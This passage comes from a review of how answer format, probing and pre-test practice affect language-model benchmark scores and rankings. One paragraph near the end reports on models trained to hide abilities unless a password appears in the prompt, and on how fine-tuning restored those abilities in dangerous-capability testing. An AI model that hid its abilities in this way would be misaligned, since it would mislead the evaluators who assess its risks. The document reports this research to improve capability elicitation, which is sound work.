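| Fill in a blank | Step 70,000 | 47.4% |
| Open question | Step 85,000 | 49.7% |
| Multiple choice | Step 99,000 | 72.3% |
| Pick the wrong answer from two options | Step 868,000 | 41.9% |
| Judge a statement true or false | Late training on long documents | 65.3% |

These failures are good evidence against a store in which a fact is either available to every format or absent, but weaker evidence against a shared store in which the model knows some facts better than others. A format counts as mastered once the model can retrieve a quarter of the facts in it, so the rest may still be too weakly known for that format. The model could then retrieve a weakly known fact in an easy format but fail to retrieve it in a harder one by the deadline, even if both formats used the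 same store.

A second test deals with part of this problem. Elhelo and colleagues took the log probability of each correct answer, adjusted for chance, and checked whether it was the sum of one number for the fact and one for the format. If some facts were simply better known and some formats harder, this sum should predict the results apart from differences between wordings. But in the final model, the interaction between fact and format explained 23% of the variance, which means the model did unusually well or badly on some facts in particular formats. The fact explained 35%, the format 3%, and differences between wordings 39%.

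The 23% may overstate the effect because the analysis uses log probabilities. Suppose a harder format lowers every fact by 2 logits, the unit in the earlier formula for skill and familiarity. The probability of a well-known fact might fall from 98% to 88%, and that of a weaker one from 50% to 12%. The log probability would then fall by 0.11 for the well-known fact and 1.43 for the weaker one. The test would show an interaction even though the format made both facts harder by the same number of logits. Repeating the analysis in logits would show how much of the 23% remains.

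Transfer also depended on the format in which a fact first appeared. When the model could already produce a fact, as in open questions, the fact later appeared in another format in 40% to 90% of cases, excluding transfer to true/false statements. When it could recognise the fact in one of the two choice formats, the range was 3% to 42%. Elhelo and colleagues suggest that recognising an answer takes less knowledge than producing it, which would also fit a model that holds all its facts in a single store, some more strongly than others.

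### Removing a fact from one format

Elhelo and colleagues then looked for the parts of a network that support one fact in one format. They considered two kinds of component: attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and neurons in the layers between them. For each combination of fact and format, they trained a set of on/off switches to find a group of components with four properties:

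- Turning the group off lowers the probability of the correct answer to chance.
- When the prompt has "xx" in place of "France", copying in the group's activity from the normal prompt restores the answer.
- Neither change affects the same fact in other formats, or other facts in the same format.
- The group is as small as possible.

They found such groups in four models from the OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 families. In OLMo 2 7B, turning off a group for a country's official language lowered accuracy on that fact in the target format by 29% to 89%, depending on the format. Accuracy on other facts, and on the same fact in other formats, fell by at most 8%. When "xx" replaced the country, copying in the group's activity recovered 69% to 102% of the lost accuracy. They measured these effects on wordings not used in the search, so the groups were not specific to particular sentences. The effect was less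 consistent in Gemma 2 27B, where the drops ranged from 10% to 93%.

The search was biased towards finding separate groups. Once it had assigned a component to one format, it could not use that component for another. Even without this rule, the groups hardly overlapped. But the search still penalised any group that affected other formats, so it would tend to avoid shared components even if they contributed most to the answers. Suppose a network stores France's language in one place and uses a different route to bring it into each kind of answer. The search would find the routes but not the place where the language is stored.

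So the experiment shows that some components matter for one fact mainly in one format, but not that the network keeps a separate copy of the fact for each format. Elhelo and colleagues acknowledge that other components may contribute and that they did not count how many groups of components support a fact within a single format. A useful control would divide the wordings of one format into two sets and search for a group of components for each. If those two groups were as separate as the groups for different formats, the separation would not be specific to format.

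The two halves of the study are also hard to connect. The training analysis used Olmo 3 models, while the removal experiments used older OLMo and Gemma models and tested only facts that those models got right in every format. The removal experiments therefore cannot show that separate components caused facts to miss their deadlines in Olmo 3.

Elhelo and colleagues also turned off the same groups while the model reasoned in writing. For facts about landmarks in Gemma 2 9B, removing the group for the tested format lowered accuracy by 20% to 72% when the model answered directly, and by 12% to 30% when it reasoned first. Removing the most damaging group from another format lowered accuracy by at most 8% without reasoning and by 11% to 31% with it. They infer that written reasoning lets a model reach a fact through the components of several formats. That would explain why a model sometimes fails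 a direct question but succeeds after reasoning. However, a longer answer also gives any damage more chances to cause an error, which could partly explain why removing another format's group lowered accuracy more when the model reasoned.

Some internal processes do seem to serve several kinds of task. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) studied how Qwen2.5 14B answers questions about false beliefs. They found one group of attention heads that tracks whether a representation differs from the current state of the world, and a later group that retrieves the answer. They conclude that general mechanisms contribute to success on these tests, though belief-specific ones may also play a part. This is compatible with the findings of Elhelo and colleagues, since a network could use a general procedure for reasoning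 and still retrieve facts in ways that depend on the format.

### Reading the probabilities

Researchers can also learn something about a model's abilities without searching for components, by comparing the probabilities it gives to a correct and an incorrect sentence. In the grammar test described near the start, Hu and Frank often got better results this way than by asking the model to judge the sentences.

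Hu and Levy argued for this method in 2023. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (Chen and Jumelet, 2026) reports their view that poor answers to explicit questions about grammar can reflect the demands of answering questions rather than a lack of grammatical knowledge.

Chen and Jumelet extended the comparison to 101 languages, using 121,305 pairs of sentences that differ in one inflection. They measured the probabilities of the sentences in three ways: with no introduction, after a short introduction in English, and after one in the language being tested. They also asked the model which sentence was correct and told it to reply with 1 or 2. Averaged over the largest model in each of six families, the three probability methods scored 78% to 84% and the explicit question scored about 70%, compared with 50% for chance. The table compares the explicit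 question with the probabilities measured without an introduction, for base models and for versions tuned to follow instructions.

| Model | Base, probabilities | Base, question | Tuned, probabilities | Tuned, question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 85.6% | 84.4% | 76.1% | 82.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 83.5% | 81.9% | 82.4% | 80.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 84.2% | 73.2% | 79.5% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 3 30B | 80.4% | 71.4% | 78.1% | 68.7% |
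| Llama 3 8B | 80.9% | 54.5% | 79.2% | 57.3% |
| TinyAya 3.35B | 76.7% | 55.0% | 74.6% | 54.8% |

Each method used the same sentence pairs, so the gaps between methods come from the format. They are largest for the two smallest models. After correction for guessing, the base Llama model scored 62% when measured by its probabilities and 9% when measured by its replies. Testing it only with questions would have suggested that it had learned almost no grammar. The gap has nearly disappeared in the newest large models, which fits the view that explicit judgement is an additional demand that better models can meet.

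Reading probabilities can also underestimate a model. The tuned Gemma 4 scored 6 points higher when it was asked than when its probabilities were read. Chen and Jumelet presented sentences to tuned models in a chat layout, where a sentence with no request may be unusual. Adding an English introduction raised the tuned Gemma 4's score from 76.1% to 79.8%, which suggests that the lack of context was part of the problem. The probability method therefore has its own format, which can be more or less familiar to a model.

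### One word in a false-belief test

Small changes of wording can also affect the probabilities. In *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026), Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn tested 17 open models on 192 stories modelled on the Sally–Anne false-belief test. In half of the stories, the character who put the object away sees someone else move it. Each story ends with either "thinks the book is in the ..." or "goes to get the book from the ...", and the researchers compared the probabilities the model assigned to the two places. They also searched the training data of the OLMo 2 models and confirmed that the stories were not in it.

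A model that tracks what the character knows should choose the original place when the character missed the move, and the new place otherwise. The table gives the share of stories in which each of two OLMo 2 base models chose the original place, calculated from the published accuracies.

| Model and wording | Character missed the move | Character saw the move | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, "thinks" | 94% | 81% | 13 points |
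| 13B, "goes to get" | 54% | 10% | 44 points |
| 32B, "thinks" | 98% | 65% | 33 points |
| 32B, "goes to get" | 83% | 25% | 58 points |

With "thinks", the 13B model usually chose the original place whether or not the character had watched the move, so it scored very well on the false-belief stories. With "goes to get", it scored close to chance on those stories, but its choices depended much more on what the character saw. The 7B model's choices depended more on what the character saw with "thinks" (a difference of 25 points) than with "goes to get" (4 points), so neither wording is always the better test.

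Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that writers tend to use "thinks" when a belief may be false, and that models learn this association. People show a similar effect, so it isn't clear that the word is only a matter of format. Kouwenhoven and colleagues did not compare the probabilities with answers to explicit questions. Their results show that controls are still needed when the question is removed, in this case the stories in which the character sees the move.

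### When information inside a model counts as a skill

He, Nie and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects*, went beyond reading probabilities and trained probes to tell acceptable sentences from unacceptable ones using a model's internal state. In tests of syntax on three small model families, the probes scored 97%, while the models scored 56.1% when asked explicitly. They treat the probe's score as the best estimate of a model's competence and the model's answers as performance.

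The difficulty is that the probe has had its own training on labelled examples, so some of the success may belong to the probe. He and colleagues guarded against this by training another probe on random numbers, with a fixed set for each sentence, and lowering the score if that probe beat chance:

corrected score = probe score × (1 + (0.5 − random score)/0.5).

If the real probe scored 90% and the random one 60%, the corrected score would be 0.90 × 0.8, or 72%. The correction reduces the credit a probe gets for exploiting quirks of the test sentences. The corrected score does not show that the model uses the information the probe finds when it writes or answers.

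In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments with biographies, a probe could read a person's employer perfectly from the network just before the text named it, yet the model could not answer a question about the employer. The probe's success predicted the model's answers only when the probe could find the employer early in the biography, before the text had given the other facts. A probe's score therefore means little unless the information is available at the point where the task needs it.

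Probabilities are somewhat better evidence of a usable skill, because a model uses them to choose its words. If it consistently gives "annoy" a higher probability than "annoys" after "The cats", it can apply the agreement rule when it writes. It may still be unable to correct a student's essay, which requires explicit judgement.

The most direct check is to change the information inside a network and see whether the output changes. Kouwenhoven and colleagues did this with the tuned OLMo 2 7B. They measured how its internal state differed between prompts containing "thinks" and "goes to get", then added that difference while the model read "goes to get". Accuracy rose on stories where the character missed the move and fell on those where the character saw it, as if the prompt had contained "thinks". The model was therefore using this information, but it reflected a habit tied to a word rather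 than a skill.

How much unusable information matters depends on the claim. Someone who wants to know whether a chatbot will answer questions correctly can ignore what a probe finds if the answers are wrong, but someone who wants to know what a model could do after a little more training needs to consider it. Allen-Zhu and Li trained one model on varied biographies of each person and another on a single biography of each, then gave both the same tuning on questions about half of the people. This tuning made almost all the facts about the other half available in the first model, but very few in the second.

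## Letting models practise the format before the test

If a model fails only because a format is unfamiliar, some practice in that format should remove the failure. Practice is the most direct test of this explanation because it makes the format more familiar without changing the test questions. It can be a few worked examples in the prompt or fine-tuning on thousands of examples. The more practice a model gets, the more likely it is to learn the skill being tested as well as the format.

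### Inoculation by fine-tuning

An early version of this test comes from Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*. Other researchers had altered existing benchmarks in ways that made models' scores collapse, and it was unclear what the collapse meant. Liu, Schwartz and Smith continued a model's training on a small number of the altered examples, much as a vaccine exposes a patient to a little of a pathogen. They then tested it on both the original and the altered questions, and distinguished three outcomes:

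- The model catches up on the altered questions and keeps its score on the original ones. Its first training set probably lacked variety.
- Neither score changes. The model probably has a weakness that some exposure cannot repair.
- The score on the original questions falls. The two sets reward different behaviour, and the model has moved from one to the other.

The main experiments used two models of the late 2010s that judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

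| Altered questions | What is different | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | "and true is true" added to the second sentence | Gap closed |
| Negation | "and false is not true" added to the second sentence | Gap closed |
| Spelling errors | A misspelt word, such as "ordets" | Little change |
| Length mismatch | "and true is true" added five times to the first sentence | Little change |
| Numerical reasoning | Sentences about quantities | Gap closed, original score fell |

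On the first two sets, one of the models closed over 90% of the gap after 100 examples, less than 0.03% of its original training set's size. A hundred examples are far too few to teach a model to draw inferences, but enough to teach it to ignore a meaningless phrase.

The same model needed only 100 examples to close the gap on numerical reasoning, which seems too few for it to have learned to reason about quantities. Liu, Schwartz and Smith found that three simple rules could score over 80% on those questions. For instance, 35% of the questions had "more than" or "less than" in the second sentence, and the answer to 95% of these was "neutral". The model had probably learned a shortcut from the practice, and its lower score on the original questions was a warning sign.

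Failure after practice is also ambiguous, because the model may just need more examples. Liu, Schwartz and Smith therefore varied the number. On the misspelt sentences, they also tried a model that read individual letters as well as whole words. It did no better, so the failures were not just due to misspelt words looking like unknown ones.

In *Diversify Your Datasets*, Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019) also object that a model may learn the practice set instead of the phenomenon behind it, and could then fail on a second set about the same phenomenon if, for example, the sentences are more complex. They controlled such features separately for numerical reasoning and for pairs like "gave Mary the book" and "gave the book to Mary", and some of their results contradicted the earlier ones.

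Practice examples in the prompt are less likely to teach the skill itself. In Lampinen's test on deeply nested clauses, described near the start, a few worked examples let the models match people. Millière and Rathkopf note that they did so even on sentences nested more deeply than those the people saw. A few examples can hardly teach English grammar, so the models had probably done worse at first only because the task was unclear.

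### Equal practice for every model

The same idea can make comparisons between models fairer. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, use "training on the test task" to mean any training that draws on knowledge of how a test works, such as adding question-and-answer templates to the training text. Unlike training on the test questions, this is legitimate, and outsiders can seldom detect it. They propose giving every model the same task-relevant training before the test. They compare this to altitude training after the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who were used to thin air had an advantage. The organisers let everyone train at altitude instead of banning it.

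Practice before the test could settle a comparison that scores alone cannot, as the earlier formula for skill and familiarity shows. In the earlier example, model A scored 88% on multiple-choice questions and 50% on open ones, model B scored 73% on both, and three explanations fitted these scores equally well. If enough practice raises any model's familiarity with either format to +2 logits and no further, and leaves its skill unchanged, the three explanations predict different scores after practice.

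| Explanation | A after practice | B after practice |
|---|---|---|
| A had extra practice with multiple choice | 88% | 95% |
| A was unused to open questions | 98% | 95% |
| Both, in equal measure | 95% | 95% |

The argument holds only if practice leaves skill unchanged and every model gets enough practice. If training stops too early, a model that began with an advantage keeps part of it.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. They compared models from before and after November 2023, around when developers began to report adding instruction data and similar material to pretraining. With the same amount of pretraining computation, the newer models scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. The researchers then trained every model on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, or on about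 600,000 mathematics problems, and tested it again. The older models improved far more than the newer ones, and the gap disappeared.

They also ran three benchmarks in the two formats that Lee and colleagues compared, multiple choice and continuations (where the model does not see the options). The table shows the gap between newer and older models. No gap below 2 points was statistically significant.

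| Benchmark | Continuations | Multiple choice | Multiple choice after practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.8 points | 6.8 points | 0.5 points |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.1 points | 12.0 points | 1.4 points |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 points | 11.4 points | 0.9 points |

The first two columns are good evidence for a format effect because they involve no extra training. The newer models led only when they had to choose among listed options, so they were better at multiple choice but did not necessarily know more. Memorisation of test questions is a less likely explanation, since it should have helped in both formats. The last column shows that practice with other questions was enough to remove the lead.

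In another check, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues created such a lead on purpose. They trained copies of the older models on the task, and these beat the untrained copies by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. Further training for both groups reduced the difference to 0.6 points on each benchmark. Task training can therefore produce a lead about as large as the newer models had, and equal practice removes nearly all of it.

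The GSM8K result is weaker evidence about familiarity with the format. The models trained three times on 600,000 problems, which contained about 200 million tokens. That much practice could teach a model how to solve school word problems as well as how to lay out an answer. The result shows that the older models could catch up with a modest amount of extra mathematics training, but not that they could already solve the problems.

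Practice narrowed the newer models' lead from 3.6 to 2.4 points on MMLU-Pro and from 1.6 to 1.3 on the hardest problems in MATH, but both gaps remained statistically significant. The remaining gaps could reflect a real difference in skill, but Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspect that the practice did not match the tests closely enough. Most of the practice questions had four options, while MMLU-Pro questions have ten, and the practice problems contained much less LaTeX than MATH, the notation that also seems to have lowered Tülu 3's scores. When the researchers cut MMLU-Pro to four options, practice reduced the gap from 4.9 points to 1.6, which was no longer significant, so they were probably right about MMLU-Pro at least.

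### Rankings before and after practice

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) named the method in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* and applied it to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They trained each model separately on each benchmark's training set, using up to 50,000 examples, which produced 1,464 trained models. They then measured how similar the model rankings were across benchmarks.

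The measure of agreement was Kendall's *τ*, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks ranked in the same order minus the share they ranked in opposite orders. Without practice, the average *τ* was 0.52, meaning that two benchmarks agreed on about 76% of model pairs on average. With practice, it rose to 0.76, or about 88%. Agreement increased for 274 of the 276 benchmark pairs.

| Comparison | *τ* without practice | *τ* with practice |
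|---|---|---|
| All pairs of benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| NQ-Open with the other benchmarks | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| GSM8K with MathQA | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| These two with commonsense benchmarks | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| All pairs, models with 7 to 8 billion parameters only | 0.19 | 0.28 |

The models had to write an answer only on NQ-Open and GSM8K. For the other benchmarks, the evaluator compared the probabilities of the possible answers. The large change for NQ-Open therefore fits the finding that a shared scoring format makes rankings more similar.

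GSM8K and MathQA come close to testing one skill in two formats, which is the case that matters most here. Both test mathematics, but MathQA is multiple-choice. Without practice, their results agreed less with each other than with results from the commonsense benchmarks. Their results agreed more with each other after practice, as we would expect if differences in familiarity had been hiding a shared skill. However, this is only one pair of benchmarks, and the models had practised mathematics as well as the formats.

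Practice also increased the share of variance in the scores that a single dimension could explain, from 70% to 86% overall and from 74% to 93% for the Qwen models alone. These figures come from principal component analysis, which finds the few dimensions that account for most of the variation in a table of scores. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a single factor dominates what they call "model potential", and that the smaller dimensions in ordinary scores may reflect how much each model had trained for particular tasks.

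Model size probably accounts for much of that factor. The largest models had 200 times as many parameters as the smallest, and scores on the first dimension rose with pretraining compute. Among models of similar size, agreement between benchmarks was much lower, even with practice. At 7 to 8 billion parameters, two benchmarks ranked only 64% of model pairs in the same order, so a ranking on one would be a poor guide for choosing between two such models.

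Another possibility is that the factor measures how well models learn from examples. A model that learned more from each training set would do better on every benchmark, whether or not it had the skills beforehand. Zhang and colleagues argue that the rankings reflect something the models had before practice. They ranked base models by how well each predicted recent text from Wikipedia and two other sites, and these rankings agreed well with the benchmark rankings after practice, with an average *τ* of 0.78. But a model that predicts text better may also learn faster, so this result does not separate existing skills from the ability to acquire them.

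Zhang and colleagues dropped five benchmarks on which more than a fifth of the models had not improved with practice, so the average excludes cases where practice often failed. They also tried a much weaker form of practice, putting five worked examples in the prompt. This raised the average *τ* from 0.52 to 0.61, over a third of the improvement from full training, even though five examples are unlikely to teach much of the skill.

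### Practice from one labelled example

Fine-tuning needs a suitable training set, which many benchmarks lack, and the choice of training set can greatly change the model's score. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, trained the same small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, varied by over 16% depending on the dataset.

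One alternative uses reinforcement learning in two stages. In the first, the model makes many attempts at a single labelled example, a question with a known answer, and a program rewards the correct attempts. In the second, the model practises on the test questions without seeing their answers. It attempts each question 32 times, and the program treats the most common answer as correct. If 14 of the 32 attempts give the answer 12 and the rest are scattered over other numbers, the program rewards those 14 attempts. Accuracy on MATH-500 varied by less than 1% across three choices of labelled example.

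Wang and Heckel applied this procedure to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to versions of it that other teams had tuned for reasoning. In published scores, the tuned versions led the base model by an average of 27 points. After the two stages, the gap almost vanished, and the base model beat several of the tuned versions. Only DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had been trained on the output of a stronger model, kept its lead. The procedure evidently doesn't make all models equal, so a lead that remains afterwards is better evidence of a difference in skill.

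The 27 points are an uncertain starting figure because the published scores came from different papers with their own test conditions, so comparing them with new scores does not isolate the effect of practice. For example, the MATH-500 score of one version of Llama 3.2 3B rose from a published 0.6% to 40.5% after practice, while that of a tuned version fell from a published 50.0% to 46.3%. The fall may be due to the different conditions or to harm from the extra training.

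The second stage also makes a model more consistent, because it rewards the model's most common answer. Suppose that 12 is the right answer in the example above. The model was right on 44% of its attempts before practice, and may be right on nearly all of them afterwards. If 12 is wrong, its accuracy on that problem may fall to zero. A model that gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one will therefore become more accurate, even in a format it knows well. A tuned model that already gives the same answer almost every time has little to gain, so the gap between the two models could close even if unfamiliarity with the format had not caused it.

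To check this, an evaluator could take 32 answers to each question from the untrained base model and score only the most common one. If that score matched the tuned models' scores, inconsistency would explain most of the gap. Whether inconsistency counts as a lack of skill depends on the claim being made. A user who asks a question once will often get the wrong answer from a model that is right 44% of the time.

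### The clinical test

Wang and Heckel also used a benchmark of real hospital cases that has no training set. The model reads a patient's history, examination findings, laboratory results and imaging reports, and names the illness. After the two stages, Gemma-3-1B's accuracy rose from 21.9%, worse than guessing, to 42.3%. MedGemma-3-4B, a medical model, went from 69.4% to 86%, and two Qwen3 models were about as accurate as doctors.

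The models had seen the correct diagnosis for only one case, so they are unlikely to have learned much medicine from the answers. They could have learned the list of possible diagnoses, which is part of the format, and they also became more consistent. Because they had practised on the test cases, the gains might not carry over to new patients. Wang and Heckel checked for this on MATH-500 by training on one half of the problems and testing on the other, and the scores on the two halves were almost the same. A similar check on the clinical cases would be useful because, unlike the mathematics problems, they share a short list of possible answers.

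The majority vote failed without the labelled example. Qwen2.5-1.5B then diagnosed appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses and scored 25.0%. A model that always gives the same answer always matches the majority, so it earns the full reward whatever the case describes. Practising an unfamiliar format from a poor starting point can therefore hide a model's skill instead of revealing it.

### Reading the answers again

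An evaluator can sometimes test for a formatting problem without giving the model any practice, by checking whether it has already given the right answer in the wrong place. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, did this for models trained on mathematics by reinforcement learning. Such models often also improve on tests outside mathematics, which looks like transfer. On one science question, the base model and the trained model both chose B, but the base model ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s" and the trained model put B in a LaTeX box marking the final answer. A program that checked only boxes marked the first answer wrong and the second right.

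Lyu took four pairs of base and trained models with 7 billion parameters and scored their outputs on three multiple-choice benchmarks in two ways. The average gain from training was 22.5 points with scoring programs copied from public code, but only 4.0 points with a program that accepted a clearly stated answer anywhere in the text, so 82% of the apparent gain came from where the models wrote their answers. The share was 77% when language models read a sample of the responses instead. The scoring programs that looked for answers in boxes were not always ones that evaluators would use on these benchmarks. For a pair of 32-billion-parameter models, almost none of the gain came from format.

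*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a related result. After short training, models used the required tags much more often and were much more accurate under a strict scorer, but their accuracy under a lenient scorer rose only modestly.

This does not explain the gap that Wang and Heckel removed, because they tested models on mathematics. Lyu found that on two mathematics benchmarks, both base and trained models already put 96% to 97% of their readable answers in a box. One of the base models was the same Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Its gains from practice in mathematics must have come mostly from something else, such as greater consistency or more answers that a program could read.

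Researchers still disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches reasoning or mainly brings out what the base model could already do. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) compares a 4-billion-parameter base model with a trained version, and recovers 90.5% of the gain by using the trained model's choice at only about 4% of positions in the text. Those few positions can decide whether a solution works, so a small change in what a model writes is not necessarily a change of format. In one problem, the base model overlooked an overlap between two families of solutions, whereas the trained model checked for it.

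### Controls for practice

When a score rises after practice, the rise may come from familiarity with the format, skill or both. An evaluator can separate them by varying what the model practises and how much. Suppose an evaluator tests two models on the same chemistry questions. Model A answers 80% correctly when the questions are in plain sentences, but only 30% when each question is an electronic form and the answer must go in a particular field. Model B knows almost none of the answers because its developer removed chemistry from its training text.

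The evaluator trains some copies of both models on forms about the colours of fruit and other copies on forms about chemistry. Every copy then answers the same 400 chemistry questions, also laid out as forms. The evaluator wrote these questions after the practice sets and kept them out of all training, so no copy can have memorised the answers.

| Practice examples | A, fruit | A, chemistry | B, fruit | B, chemistry |
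|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 61% | 60% | 1% | 2% |
| 100 | 76% | 77% | 2% | 4% |
| 1,000 | 77% | 81% | 2% | 17% |
| 10,000 | 77% | 88% | 2% | 46% |

A model can't learn chemistry by practising on forms about fruit, so A's rise from 30% to 77% is good evidence that it already knew the chemistry but was unfamiliar with the form. Its score also stops rising after about 100 examples, as we would expect once a model has learned a simple layout. With 400 questions, the standard error of a score near 77% is √(0.77 × 0.23/400), or about 2 points, so the remaining difference from 80% may be due to chance.

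Practice on chemistry keeps helping after that point because the larger practice sets teach the subject. Model B started with no knowledge of chemistry and reached 46%. An evaluator who had tried only 10,000 chemistry forms would have seen A gain 58 points and B gain 45, and might have concluded that both models already knew the chemistry before practising. B is not a perfect control, because a model that knows no chemistry may learn it faster or more slowly than one that knows some.

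If practice on fruit forms had left A at 30% and practice on chemistry forms had raised its score, the result would be harder to interpret. A might have lacked the chemistry knowledge, or the fruit forms might have left out a part of the format that matters only in chemistry, such as how to type a formula. The evaluator could test the second explanation with forms that ask the model to copy a given formula into the field.

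Published studies have used versions of some of these controls. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues removed the gap on HellaSwag, a test of everyday scenes, by having models practise on multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, which is close to practice on unrelated content. In reinforcement learning, a researcher can reward a model for using the right layout whether or not its answer is correct. Lyu cites a finding that rewarding a model just for producing a box gave about half the gain on MATH-500 that rewarding correct answers did. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) uses the same control for a method that rewards confident answers. The method usually beat the layout reward, which suggests that it taught more than format, but it sometimes did no better or slightly worse.

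It also helps to include a model known to have the skill. If practice doesn't bring out the skill in that model, it isn't a fair test of whether other models have it. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt and Roger (2024) trained models to hide certain abilities unless the prompt contained a password, and found that a few high-quality demonstrations were often enough to restore those abilities fully.

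These controls are a practical way to distinguish training that teaches a model something from training that brings out what it already had. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes formal definitions of this difference.

### What a model could do and what a user gets

A score after practice measures something different from a score without it. Zhang and colleagues distinguish a model's potential, meaning what it can achieve after adaptation, from its readiness for use as it is. A company that plans to fine-tune a model on its own documents should care more about potential. Someone who types a question into a chatbot gets the model without the practice. One version of Llama 3.2 scored 0.6% on MATH-500 before practice and 40.5% after it, so the unpractised model would be nearly useless to that person for mathematics, even if it already had most of the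 ability it needed.

The best model can also differ between the two questions. In the study by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, practice moved models by an average of 4.8 places in the MMLU ranking, and by as many as 16. A buyer who chose a base model by its unpractised score could easily pick one that others would outperform after fine-tuning.

In tests for dangerous abilities, a low score without practice is little reassurance if other people can train the model further. Greenblatt and Roger recommend fine-tuning because simple prompts often fail to bring out everything a model can do. They warn that fine-tuning may be unreliable without good demonstrations, which may be unavailable when a model's hidden abilities exceed those of the people writing them. It may not matter much whether practice revealed a dangerous ability or taught it, as long as other people have the resources to repeat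 that practice.

Some companies do not easily allow outsiders to fine-tune their models, so evaluators sometimes have to rely mainly on worked examples in the prompt to give a model practice. Users can supply such examples too, so a score with a few examples is a reasonable estimate of what a careful user could get today. The score will understate the model's potential if the format takes more than a few examples to learn.
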